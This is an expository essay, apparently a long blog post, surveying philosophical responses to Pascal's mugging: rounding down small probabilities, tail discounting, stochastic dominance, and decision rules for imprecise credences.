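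His evidence doesn't justify that. If he can establish only that the probability is below 10^-15, the expected loss could be as high as eight millionths of a life, or $80 at roughly the $10 million per life that American regulators use. A cautious person would turn down the penny and also refuse the mugger, but she can't explain both decisions by treating both probabilities as zero.

A commenter on Sotala's post suggests a threshold based on his own fallibility. Among roughly ten billion living people, at least one is presumably having experiences that have nothing to do with reality, and he can't rule out being that person. He therefore sees little reason to worry about probabilities below one in ten billion. Another commenter replies that we should ignore the possibility of being undetectably insane mainly because a person in that condition has no idea which choices would turn out well,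 which would be equally true if the condition were common. This is a good reason to ignore possibilities that don't favour one action over another, but in the mugger's story, paying is better.

### A lottery with no likely outcomes

Size-based rounding depends on how an agent divides up the possibilities. Pruss (2022) describes a game in which someone picks a whole number at random from −1 to N, and the player receives that many dollars. Suppose the player treats any probability below one in a million as zero, and N is 2 million. The player will win about $1 million on average and can lose at most $1. But each of the 2,000,002 outcomes has a probability just below one in 2 million, so the player will ignore all of them.

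Perhaps she should ignore unlikely outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. Pruss objects that this doesn't tell her which ones to ignore. She could start with the smallest prizes or the largest, and the value of the game depends on her choice.

The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that the player combine neighbouring outcomes before she discounts anything. She could treat all the prizes between $900,000 and $1 million as one outcome with a probability of about 5%. This works well for Pruss's game, where the prizes form an obvious scale, but in other cases it's unclear what counts as a neighbour. The target could consider the Operator's promise by itself or group it with every other way in which handing over a wallet might bring an enormous reward. The wider group has a higher probability, which might be above the threshold.

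Another option is to ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a blog post on these theories, versions of this approach either violate dominance principles or produce cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). A dominance principle forbids choosing an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. An agent can avoid simple violations by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but according to the post, this fails in more complicated cases.

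Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. The agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the right tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below some threshold ε, and in the left tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below ε. She compares gambles by their expected value without the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. In Pruss's game, this removes a couple of numbers from each end and leaves the average unchanged. The mugger's reward is in the right tail, so the target still refuses.

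### Small risks that add up

Tail discounting doesn't help when an agent faces a long series of separate decisions. A rough calculation from British accident figures puts the chance of serious injury at about 8 in a million each time a person crosses a road without looking. If she ignored probabilities below one in 100,000, she would never look. But if she crossed once a day for 80 years, or about 29,000 times, her chance of serious injury would be about 20%.

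A commenter on Sotala's post points out that a similar problem arises within a single decision. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million different diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time will ignore them all, yet the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. It seems wrong for a decision about diet to depend on how doctors classify diseases.

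The commenter also describes an "Inverse Lottery" to exploit people who ignore small probabilities. Each of its 10,000 tickets gives the holder $1, except for one randomly chosen ticket, whose holder must pay $20,000. A person who ignores chances of one in 10,000 will see each ticket as a free dollar. If every ticket is taken, the organiser pays out $9,999 and collects $20,000.

Sharp thresholds create another oddity. If someone lives for 80 years and ignores anything she expects to happen less than once in that time, she will ignore a terrible event that happens every 80.01 years. If it happened every 79.99 years instead, preventing it could become the whole purpose of her life. Another commenter considered phasing out concern gradually, from events expected once in a lifetime to events a hundred times rarer, but realised that if the event is bad enough, this only moves the jump from events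 that happen once in 80 years to events that happen once in 8,000.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, raise a similar objection to risk managers, who call a risk small enough to ignore "de minimis". They argue that any threshold will either lead people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as someone's certain death, or be unusable by people with ordinary abilities and information. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-10-million chance of dying. A regulator who considers one person at a time, with a threshold of one in a million, will ignore the chemical, although it will kill about 800 people. If she considers all the risks from all her decisions together, she needs far more information than anyone has. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, restate the dilemma as a choice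 between applying the principle locally and globally, and argue that it has problems either way.

None of these examples closely resembles the mugging. Richard Chappell imagines a billion people who each own a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid. If every owner ignores that chance, nobody fires and everyone dies. If they all fire, there is about a 63% chance that at least one missile stops the asteroid. A defender of rounding down can reply that the owners should consider their combined chance of success, since they are making the same decision together.

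That reply doesn't commit anyone to paying the mugger. Even if a billion people each handed him a wallet, the chance that any of them would receive a fortune would still be tiny, because he either has magic powers or he doesn't, so the payments aren't independent attempts. The examples of roads, diseases and missiles show that an agent should add up independent risks before deciding what to ignore, but the mugger's promise would still be negligible after she did so.

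### The devil's 50,000 trades

Adding up risks doesn't remove every difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^-21, and dies that night.

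Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. They show that any theory for comparing gambles must therefore have one of three unattractive features:

- A timid theory sometimes rejects a slightly less likely prize in favour of a more likely one, no matter how much larger the less likely prize is.
- A reckless theory gives up any sure finite prize for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
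- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B to be better than C without A being better than C.

Size-based rounding avoids the recklessness of paying Pascal's mugger, but it is too timid. A tail discounter must say that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below her threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. She also still accepts some very unlikely gambles. If her threshold is 0.00001, she will give up any sure prize for a large enough prize at a probability of 0.000011, which hardly seems more sensible than doing so at 0.00001.

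Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity using only small, apparently harmless changes. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes a win save 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each later change also multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. On a timid theory, changes like these must at some point fail to add up to an improvement. For a tail discounter, this happens when the chance of winning starts just above her threshold and ends just below it.

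Timidity can also make a decision depend on people it doesn't affect. If an agent is timid because there is a limit to how much value the world can contain, helping hundreds of millions of people in poverty could be nearly worthless, provided enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies.

Recklessness has its own problems. On a reckless theory, some prize x₁ is so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats some sure prize x₀, some prize x₂ is so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats x₁ for sure, and so on. A gamble that gives a 1/2^n chance of winning xₙ for every n ≥ 1 is then better than any prize it could yield, so the winner would always prefer to hand back the prize and play again. A reckless agent who values an infinite prize above every finite one will also prefer any chance of it to any finite prize for sure, which leads back to Pascal's Wager.

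Without transitivity, a person could like every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But then the better-than relation doesn't determine where she should stop, and if her preferences form a cycle, someone could charge her a little for each swap until she is back to her first ticket.

An evidence-based rounder faces this choice too. All the probabilities the devil states are treated as known in the story, so she has no reason to ignore any of them and will accept all 50,000 trades unless she has another rule. The mugger can't exploit this by offering to reward his target if a fair coin lands heads 100 times, because the chance that he could deliver the reward is still unknown, even though the chance of 100 heads is known.

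Being reckless only about well-supported chances may be less bad than it sounds. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that we may dislike long shots partly because we would have doubts about any real one, such as whether someone is tricking us or whether we are hallucinating. Without such doubts, they say, taking the gamble might be reasonable. If so, we are reluctant to pay the mugger mostly because he lacks evidence, and a threshold on the size of the probability would be the wrong way to express that reluctance.

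### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Another proposal is that the agent should ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes, whatever their probability, and maximise expected utility over the rest. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride normally takes 20 minutes, a longer one needs an explanation, such as a breakdown. Losing at poker with three of a kind is unlucky, but it needs no special explanation.

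Ignoring possibilities for being too abnormal, rather than too improbable, avoids some of the trouble with dividing them up. Suppose one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and you are thinking of drilling into a wall. With a probability threshold of one in 15,000, you could ignore each kind separately, at one in 20,000, but not asbestos in general. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. Finding asbestos of either kind is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind. Lotteries aren't a problem either, since no winning number needs a special explanation.

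This approach also fits Pascal's mugging. If the mugger were an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, that would need more explaining than almost anything else that could happen, and the target can see this without estimating a probability. Promising a larger reward doesn't make it any less abnormal for the mugger to be an Operator.

Critics answer that abnormal things can be common and dangerous. Diabetes is a departure from how the body normally works, but doctors would be foolish to ignore it when treatment is so effective. Low levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are normal in some areas. Extreme levels are more abnormal and more harmful, so a person who ignored the most abnormal outcomes would ignore the worst ones.

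Lundgren and Stefánsson raise an objection that applies to any kind of rounding. Suppose a town is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. An official who ignores that risk will regard the paints as equally good, though one is never better than the other and is sometimes worse. A defender of rounding can accept this and say that if she is really ignoring the risk, the paints are equal for her purposes. It would be more sensible for her to use the risk as a tie-breaker. That doesn't help the mugger, because his target has to give something up to get the tiny chance, so there is no tie to break.

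### Refusing without a threshold

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to justify refusing the mugger without setting any probability to zero. He replaces expected utility maximization with a weaker rule, on which rationality requires only that an agent avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

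By itself this seems far too weak. Compare a sure gain of 1 with a 50% chance of gaining 3. The sure gain is more likely to reach 1 and the gamble is more likely to reach 3, so neither dominates. But Tarsney points out that people who care about the total amount of value in the world are very uncertain about how much there already is. Let β(t) be the probability density of that background total at t. If this density is spread widely enough and changes slowly enough, gaining 1 for sure raises the chance of reaching a total of t by about β(t), while the gamble raises it by about 0.5 × 3 × β(t), or 1.5β(t). This holds for every t, so the gamble now dominates.

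Extreme long shots are different. The mugger delivers with probability p, so his promise can't raise the chance of reaching any particular total by more than p, however much he offers. Paying him costs c, and this lowers the chance of reaching t by the probability that the background total lies between t and t + c. Paying can therefore dominate refusing only if

p ≥ the probability that the background total lies between t and t + c, for every t

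The stake N doesn't appear in this condition, so if the target's credence is too low to satisfy it, he may refuse a promise of any size.

Bostrom's Pascal cares about his own happy days and values his wallet at one of them. Suppose he is sure that he will otherwise have between zero and 30,000 more. Some one-day interval in that range must have a probability of at least 1/30,000, so he may refuse any mugger whose chance of keeping the promise is below that. His own estimate of that chance, 10^-16, is low enough. By the rule of three, a record of 90,000 promises, all broken, would put the upper limit on the chance at 1/30,000, so Pascal could support his refusal with ordinary data if those promises were relevantly similar to the mugger's.

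The result is less reassuring for a target who cares about everyone. If his uncertainty about the total value in the world is spread evenly over 10^30 units, no interval of width 1 has a probability above 10^-30, and a credence of 10^-16 no longer guarantees that he may refuse. Stochastic dominance also permits refusing without requiring it, so a target who pays hasn't made a mistake. And it permits refusing much better offers than a mugger's. Someone with no background uncertainty could turn down a $1 ticket with a 99% chance of winning $1 million, because keeping the dollar gives him a slightly better chance of not ending up worse off.

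## Refusing to give a single number

Expected utility theory needs a single number for the probability of the mugger's claim, and so does rounding down, which replaces that number with zero. The target could instead say that his evidence puts the probability between zero and 10^-18, and that he has no grounds for being more exact.

Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) describes the usual model, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Each function assigns an exact probability to every claim. The person believes whatever all the functions agree on, and has no settled opinion where they differ. For example, Rinard is more confident that she will someday find a four-leafed clover than that pigs fly, and less confident of it than that a fair coin will land heads, but she has no exact credence in it.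 Elga argues against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, but admits that when evidence is sparse, a very precise degree of belief seems wrong even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Given his range, the target is sure that the mugger is less likely to be genuine than a fair coin is to land heads 59 times in a row (a probability of 1.7 × 10^-18). He can't say whether the mugger is more or less likely to be genuine than the coin is to land heads 99 times in a row (1.6 × 10^-30). If he could say "more likely", every probability function in his set would assign a probability above 10^-30 to the mugger being genuine, and he should pay 1 for a promise of 10^30.

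### Three rules for choosing with a range

Suppose the agent says only that p, the probability that the mugger delivers, is between 0 and 10^-18. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, and paying has an expected utility of pN − c, where N is the promised payoff and c is the cost of paying. With N = 10^30 and c = 1, that is −1 if p is 0 and about 10^12 if p is 10^-18. Paying breaks even at p = 10^-30, which is inside the range, so maximising expected utility doesn't determine whether to pay.

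*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases. One of them, Γ-maximin, selects the act whose lowest expected value is highest. That value is −1 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the target refuses. A larger promise doesn't change this, because paying is still worth −1 when p is zero.

Another rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that is best on at least one probability in the range. Refusing is best at probabilities below 10^-30 and paying is best at those above it, so the target may do either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues write in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules agree with expected utility theory when the set contains only one probability function, and that both exclude an option if another is better on every function. *A Decision Theory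 for Imprecise Probabilities* proposes a different verdict when the functions disagree. It would be indeterminate whether the target may pay, just as it can be indeterminate whether a shade of orange counts as red.

The target could also give the best case a weight of α and the worst case a weight of 1 − α. Paying is then worth

α × (10^12 − 1) + (1 − α) × (−1) = α × 10^12 − 1

He should therefore pay if α is above 10^-12. Someone who gives the best case a weight of one in a billion still values the offer at 999. This rule amounts to using a single credence of α × 10^-18, so the mugger can overcome any positive α by promising more.

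Ranges have one clear advantage over rounding down. Suppose the target is offered a penny for a deal in which everyone on Earth dies if the mugger is an Operator. He would accept if he rounded that probability down to zero. With a range up to 10^-18 and the same $10 million per life, his expected loss could be as high as 8 cents, so the worst-case rule tells him to turn down the penny. Under the same rule, he also refuses the mugger's promise.

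Refusing to give a single number can lead someone to miss a guaranteed profit when bets come in pairs. Suppose one bet costs 1 and pays 10^30 if the mugger is an Operator, and another pays 2 now and costs 10^30 if he is. Together they guarantee a profit of 1. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately will reject both, and E-admissibility permits this. With any single credence he would have accepted at least one, because their expected values add up to 1. Elga raised this kind of problem in 2010, and Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, calls it one of the main challenges to imprecise credences. The mugger's target can secure the profit by judging the bets together, if he knows that both are coming.

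### When the mugger makes a threat

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat instead of a promise. Suppose he threatens a loss of 10^30 that paying would prevent, and the probability that he is telling the truth has the same range as before. Paying costs 1 whatever the probability, while refusing has an expected loss between 0 and 10^12. Refusing is far worse in the worst case, so a target who follows the worst-case rule pays.

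The table adds two more rules. A person can choose the act with the better best case, or the act whose greatest possible regret is smaller. Her regret at any probability in the range is how far the act she chose falls short of the better one. The greatest possible regret is about 10^12 for refusing and 1 for paying.

| Rule | Promise of 10^30 | Threat of 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Refuse | Pay |
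| Best best case | Pay | Refuse |
| Best on some probability | Either | Either |
| Equal weight on best and worst | Pay | Pay |
| Least possible regret | Pay | Pay |

At each probability, paying is better than refusing by pN − c in both versions. A rule that compares the two acts one probability at a time, like E-admissibility or least regret, therefore gives the same result for promises and threats. The worst-case rule instead compares the lowest value of each act. A threat lowers that value only for refusing, so a mugger who knows that his target uses this rule should threaten him rather than promise a reward.

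Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, uses two lotteries to show how strange the worst-case rule can be. One pays $100 if someone draws a red ball and $200 otherwise. The other pays $99 for a red ball and $10,000 otherwise. If nobody knows the probabilities, the rule recommends the first lottery because its lowest payout is $1 higher. Duncan therefore favours John Rawls's limits on the rule. Under these limits, the rule is reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst case for the chosen act is satisfactory, and the worst case for the rejected act is intolerable.

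Rawls's conditions don't help the target justify refusing. When the mugger makes a promise, the worst that can happen if the target pays is that he loses his wallet, which is tolerable. When the mugger makes a threat, all three conditions are met and they favor paying, since losing five dollars is bearable and the alternative is a catastrophe.

Duncan also calculates how improbable a punishment must be before the worst-case rule permits someone to ignore it. The top of the probability range must be no higher than what the person would lose by avoiding the punishment, divided by what they would lose by suffering it. For the mugging this ratio is c/N, the same threshold that a single credence had to meet.

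### Zero at the bottom of the range

Philosophers have debated such ranges in connection with Pascal's Wager. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, observes that Pascal's conclusion is supposed to hold for every probability function except those that give God's existence a probability of zero. These functions could belong to different people, or they could be different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. If her range includes zero, at least one of her functions gives the infinite reward no weight. Provided she would be better off as a non-believer in a world without God, that function favours not believing, and rationality doesn't require her to wager.

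Duncan replies that a range with zero at the bottom is dogmatic. He doesn't believe in God, but says that a booming voice from above, followed by a proof of Goldbach's Conjecture written in the sky, could change his mind. Yet under Bayes' rule, a probability that starts at zero stays there, so no experience could raise the bottom of the range. He also doubts that it could be rational to refuse to pay even a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

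Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, agrees with Hájek that the wager fails for anyone whose range includes zero, but argues that no rational person has such a range for a claim that could be true or false. Neiva has doubts about banning zero in general, because learning that something is true reduces the probability of its negation to zero. But he thinks a rational person shouldn't start with zero in her range for God's existence. If a range always includes zero and evidence narrows it to a single number, that number must be zero.

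Whether the range includes zero matters much less when the stakes are finite. Only a probability of exactly zero can justify refusing an infinite reward, but against a promise of 10^30, a probability of 10^-31 works as well as zero. The target can therefore accept Rinard's conclusion and say that his range contains every positive number up to 10^-18 but not zero. Pascal's Wager would still work on a person with this range, but for any finite promise N, the range contains probabilities below c/N, at which refusing is best. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue asks Pascal for a lower bound above zero, and Pascal could answer that his range excludes zero but has no smallest number.

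This also answers the finite version of the wager that Hájek and Jackson describe in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. They point out that the wager's audience is finite, so some member of it has the smallest positive probability for God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that person. The argument assumes that each person's probability is a single number, or at least has a lower bound above zero.

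Duncan's complaint about dogmatism still applies, because excluding zero doesn't make learning any easier. In an example from Rinard's earlier paper, the marbles in an urn are either all green or only one-tenth green, and a person's credence that they are all green covers every number between 0 and 1. Each green marble she draws multiplies the odds that they are all green by 10 under every probability function in her set. After four billion green marbles in a row, her credence still covers every number between 0 and 1, because for any final probability, some function started low enough to end up there.

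The same would happen to the target if a giant silhouette appeared in the sky. Suppose the silhouette is 10^30 times as likely if the mugger is genuine as if he is lying. The top of the target's range rises from 10^-18 to almost 1, but the bottom doesn't move. The target would go from thinking the mugger was almost certainly lying to having almost no opinion, and E-admissibility would still permit him to refuse.

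He can give each promise its own range of probabilities, with a positive lower bound that falls faster than the promise grows. For a promise of 10^30 the range might start at 10^-33, and for a promise of 10^40 at 10^-44. Refusing would then be permissible for promises of every size, but strong enough evidence could still raise the range for any particular promise. If the same positive lower bound applied to every promise, the mugger could name a promise large enough to make paying better on every probability function. If the lower bound were zero, no evidence of finite strength could raise it.

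Imprecision helps the target most here. If he has a single credence function, he has to defend as correct a prior that falls as the promised payoff grows. With a set of functions, he only has to show that his evidence doesn't rule out one function of this kind. But he can then no longer argue that he must refuse, because paying is still the better choice under other functions in the set.

Some parts of the debate over Pascal's wager become simpler in the mugging, where the stakes are finite. Neiva says several rules can't settle whether to wager until we know whether a religious life is happier than a secular one in a world without God, which he regards as partly an empirical question. But if the mugger is a fraud, the target is plainly better off keeping his wallet. Hájek and others object that flipping a coin to decide whether to wager has the same infinite expected value as wagering outright.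 In the mugging, flipping a coin halves the expected value of paying.

Duncan's own view is less helpful to the target. He thinks permissive rules permit too much. Suppose a free ticket pays $3,000 with a probability somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so its expected value is between $0 and $2,000. Another free ticket pays $5,997 with a probability somewhere between 1/3 and 1, so its expected value is between $1,999 and $5,997. The ranges overlap by a dollar, so a rule that Hájek suggested leaves it indeterminate which ticket is better, though almost everyone would take the second. Duncan prefers the least-regret rule or a weighting of best and worst cases. Both favour believing in God in Pascal's wager and paying the mugger.

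### Does paying make the reward more likely?

These calculations assumed that refusing brings nothing. Strictly, the target's choice depends on the difference

d = P(reward if he pays) − P(reward if he refuses)

and paying is better by dN − c. Lack of data helps the target more here, because it may leave him unable to tell whether d is positive.

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a Stranger helps Pascal by asking what might happen if he declines. One of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The Stranger asks the mugger for even a lower bound on the chances of such outcomes, and the mugger has no answer. Pascal had considered the mugger's reward only because the mugger mentioned it. Once he also considers rewards that nobody mentioned, he sees no reason to think that paying has the higher expected value, so he treats the two options as equal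 and keeps his wallet.

Exact equality is a very strong claim, since any d above 10^-30 would make paying better. The target can defend a weaker claim. If he knows only that each probability is at most 10^-18, then d could be anywhere from −10^-18 to 10^-18, and paying could be better or worse than refusing by as much as about 10^12.

It would take an enormous amount of data to settle the matter by counting. Suppose both probabilities are about 10^-18 and they differ by 10^-30. If n people paid and n refused, the difference between the frequencies of rewards in the two groups would typically vary by about

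√(2 × 10^-18 / n)

This random variation shrinks to 10^-30 only when n is about 2 × 10^42. By comparison, if an event never happened in 3 × 10^30 trials, that would be enough to put an upper limit of 10^-30 on its probability. It can therefore be much harder to determine the sign of a tiny difference than to show that a probability is tiny.

The target's position also improves under the other rules. Suppose he allows any combination of probabilities up to 10^-18 for the two rewards. Paying is then worth between −1 and 10^12 − 1, and refusing is worth between 0 and 10^12. Refusing has the better worst case and the better best case, each by 1, so it comes out ahead on any weighting of the two. Its maximum regret is also smaller. The same is true of a threat if paying might bring the disaster as easily as refusing might. E-admissibility still permits him to pay, but none of the other rules recommends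 it, and a larger promise or threat widens both ranges by the same amount.

These equal ranges can't come from counting outcomes. If a million people had paid such muggers and a billion had refused, and nobody had received anything, the upper limits would be 3 × 10^-6 for payers and 3 × 10^-9 for refusers. Anyone who gave some weight to the best case would then favour paying, only because fewer people had tried it. To justify equal ranges, the target has to argue that nothing he knows favours either act.

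### What the mugger's word is worth

Hiller and Hasan's mugger protests that he has given Pascal his word, while the rewards for refusing are idle speculation. This objection is serious even if his word counts for very little. Suppose every function in the target's set makes the reward 0.1% less likely if he refuses than if he pays. The two ranges are almost identical: 0 to 10^-18 for paying and 0 to 0.999 × 10^-18 for refusing. But at the top of the range, paying is better by 10^-21 × 10^30, or a billion, and all the verdicts in the table apply again.

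The ranges for two claims can fail to show a comparison like this. Rinard notes that a person can have the same range for both and still be more confident of one, because every function in her set gives it a higher probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* also warns that ranges leave out information about what a person believes. The target therefore needs at least one reasonable function on which the mugger's promise is no reason to pay, or is a reason not to.

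Hiller and Hasan suggest distrusting the promise because someone with vast powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, whereas an ordinary swindler would. If beings with such powers are a thousand times less likely than other people to demand wallets in alleys, the demand lowers the odds that the mugger has such powers by a factor of a thousand. A swindler also has more reason to name an enormous stake if he knows that his victim multiplies stakes by probabilities.

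However, this makes the mugger less likely to be genuine without showing that refusing is as likely as paying to bring the reward. Suppose the target's credence in the mugger's powers falls from 10^-18 to 10^-21. If a being with those powers would reward him 90% of the time for paying and 10% of the time for refusing, d is still 8 × 10^-22, and paying is worth about 800 million.

To reverse the sign, the target needs a rival story in which refusing brings the reward. Perhaps a powerful being tests whether people will hand over a wallet when promised a huge payoff, and rewards those who refuse. This being would make the same speech as an honest Operator, so the likelihood ratio between the two stories is 1. The speech makes both stories more probable than they were before the mugger spoke, but which is more probable depends on the target's prior.

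The mugger can reply that people who promise something for money usually deliver it more often when they are paid. That is true of shopkeepers, who need the money, but a being who can grant any number of happy days has no obvious use for 10 livres, so a test may explain his request better than a sale. However, the test story is more elaborate, and the target has probably thought of it only because he wants to keep his wallet. Neither consideration seems strong enough to make every reasonable function agree on the sign of d. If reasonable functions may disagree about it, the target may refuse a promise of any size.

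One worry is that the same reasoning would permit any choice in every decision. Buying a loaf of bread might also please or offend an Operator. If the target's probability functions differ about that, the expected value of buying bread ranges from negative trillions to positive trillions, and E-admissibility permits him not to buy it, even if he starves. He can avoid this if every function assigns the same probability to an Operator rewarding him whether he buys bread or not, perhaps because nobody has ever connected the two. He would then admit that the mugger's speech has made a difference, though not that it favours paying.

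Hiller and Hasan make a similar distinction with ordinary risks. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so Pascal shouldn't ignore the risk. He also steps back from the mugger, who might knock him out, because moving away makes every way of being knocked out less likely. In both cases he knows which act increases the risk, even if he can't say by how much.

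### Numbers with no evidence behind them

Briggs argues in *Pascal's Mugging Is Silly* that the mugger is wrong to assume that his promise has a probability by itself. On Briggs's view, a probability exists only relative to stated evidence. If Pascal's evidence is that the mugger is a lunatic, the probability that he will deliver is 0, and a more extravagant promise is further evidence of lunacy. If Pascal's only evidence is that the mugger might pay, this is equivalent to "he might or might not pay", which is true of anything and supports no number.

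Briggs is right that the mugger has to say what the probability is based on. But the target's credence is already relative to his evidence, so the mugger can use Pr(Y given E) in his calculation and proceed as before. Calling the mugger a lunatic also doesn't justify a probability of exactly 0, because it is logically possible for a lunatic to have magic powers. Briggs himself allows that the answer may only be close to 0, depending on how Pascal words his evidence, and that is enough for the mugger's argument.

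His case in which the evidence supports no number is more promising. Hájek and Jackson discuss a similar response to Pascal's Wager, on which God's existence has no probability at all, so wagering has no defined expected utility. If the mugger's claim has no probability either, he can't show that the target must pay, as with de Blanc's undefined sums. But the target can't use expected utility to justify refusing, so he would need some other reason to keep his wallet.

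Richard Chappell has proposed that a gamble is "Pascalian" because its probability lacks support, not because it is small. Suppose an election significantly affects N people and a single vote has about a 1/N chance of changing the result for the better. As N grows, the chance shrinks and the stake grows, so the value of voting stays about the same. Chappell sees no reason to stop voting once the chance falls below some threshold, because well-understood models support the number. He would say the same about an asteroid-tracking programme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, if that figure came from extensive astronomical observation. A Pascalian probability is more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

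If the chance of changing the election is between 0.1/N and 10/N, and the stake is N, voting is worth between 0.1 and 10. Anyone who loses less than 0.1 by voting should vote under every rule in the table. But the mugger's offer is worth anywhere from −1 to 10^12, so whether to accept it depends on the rule.

The forum post Chappell was responding to, *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, gives examples from engineering. A building collapses perhaps once per million years of use, or less often, and a single careful inspection changes that rate only slightly. Nobody thinks the inspector is falling for Pascal's mugging. She may not know within a factor of a hundred how much her work reduces the risk, but she has good reason to think it does.

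Chappell suggests that an adjustment like Karnofsky's would then shrink the made-up estimates, roughly in proportion to the size of their claims. Another commenter agrees that poorly supported estimates deserve a discount, but thinks people should include it in the number and then use the result without discounting it again. The mugger's target would then have to choose one sceptical prior, which needs more support than using a range of priors that includes it.
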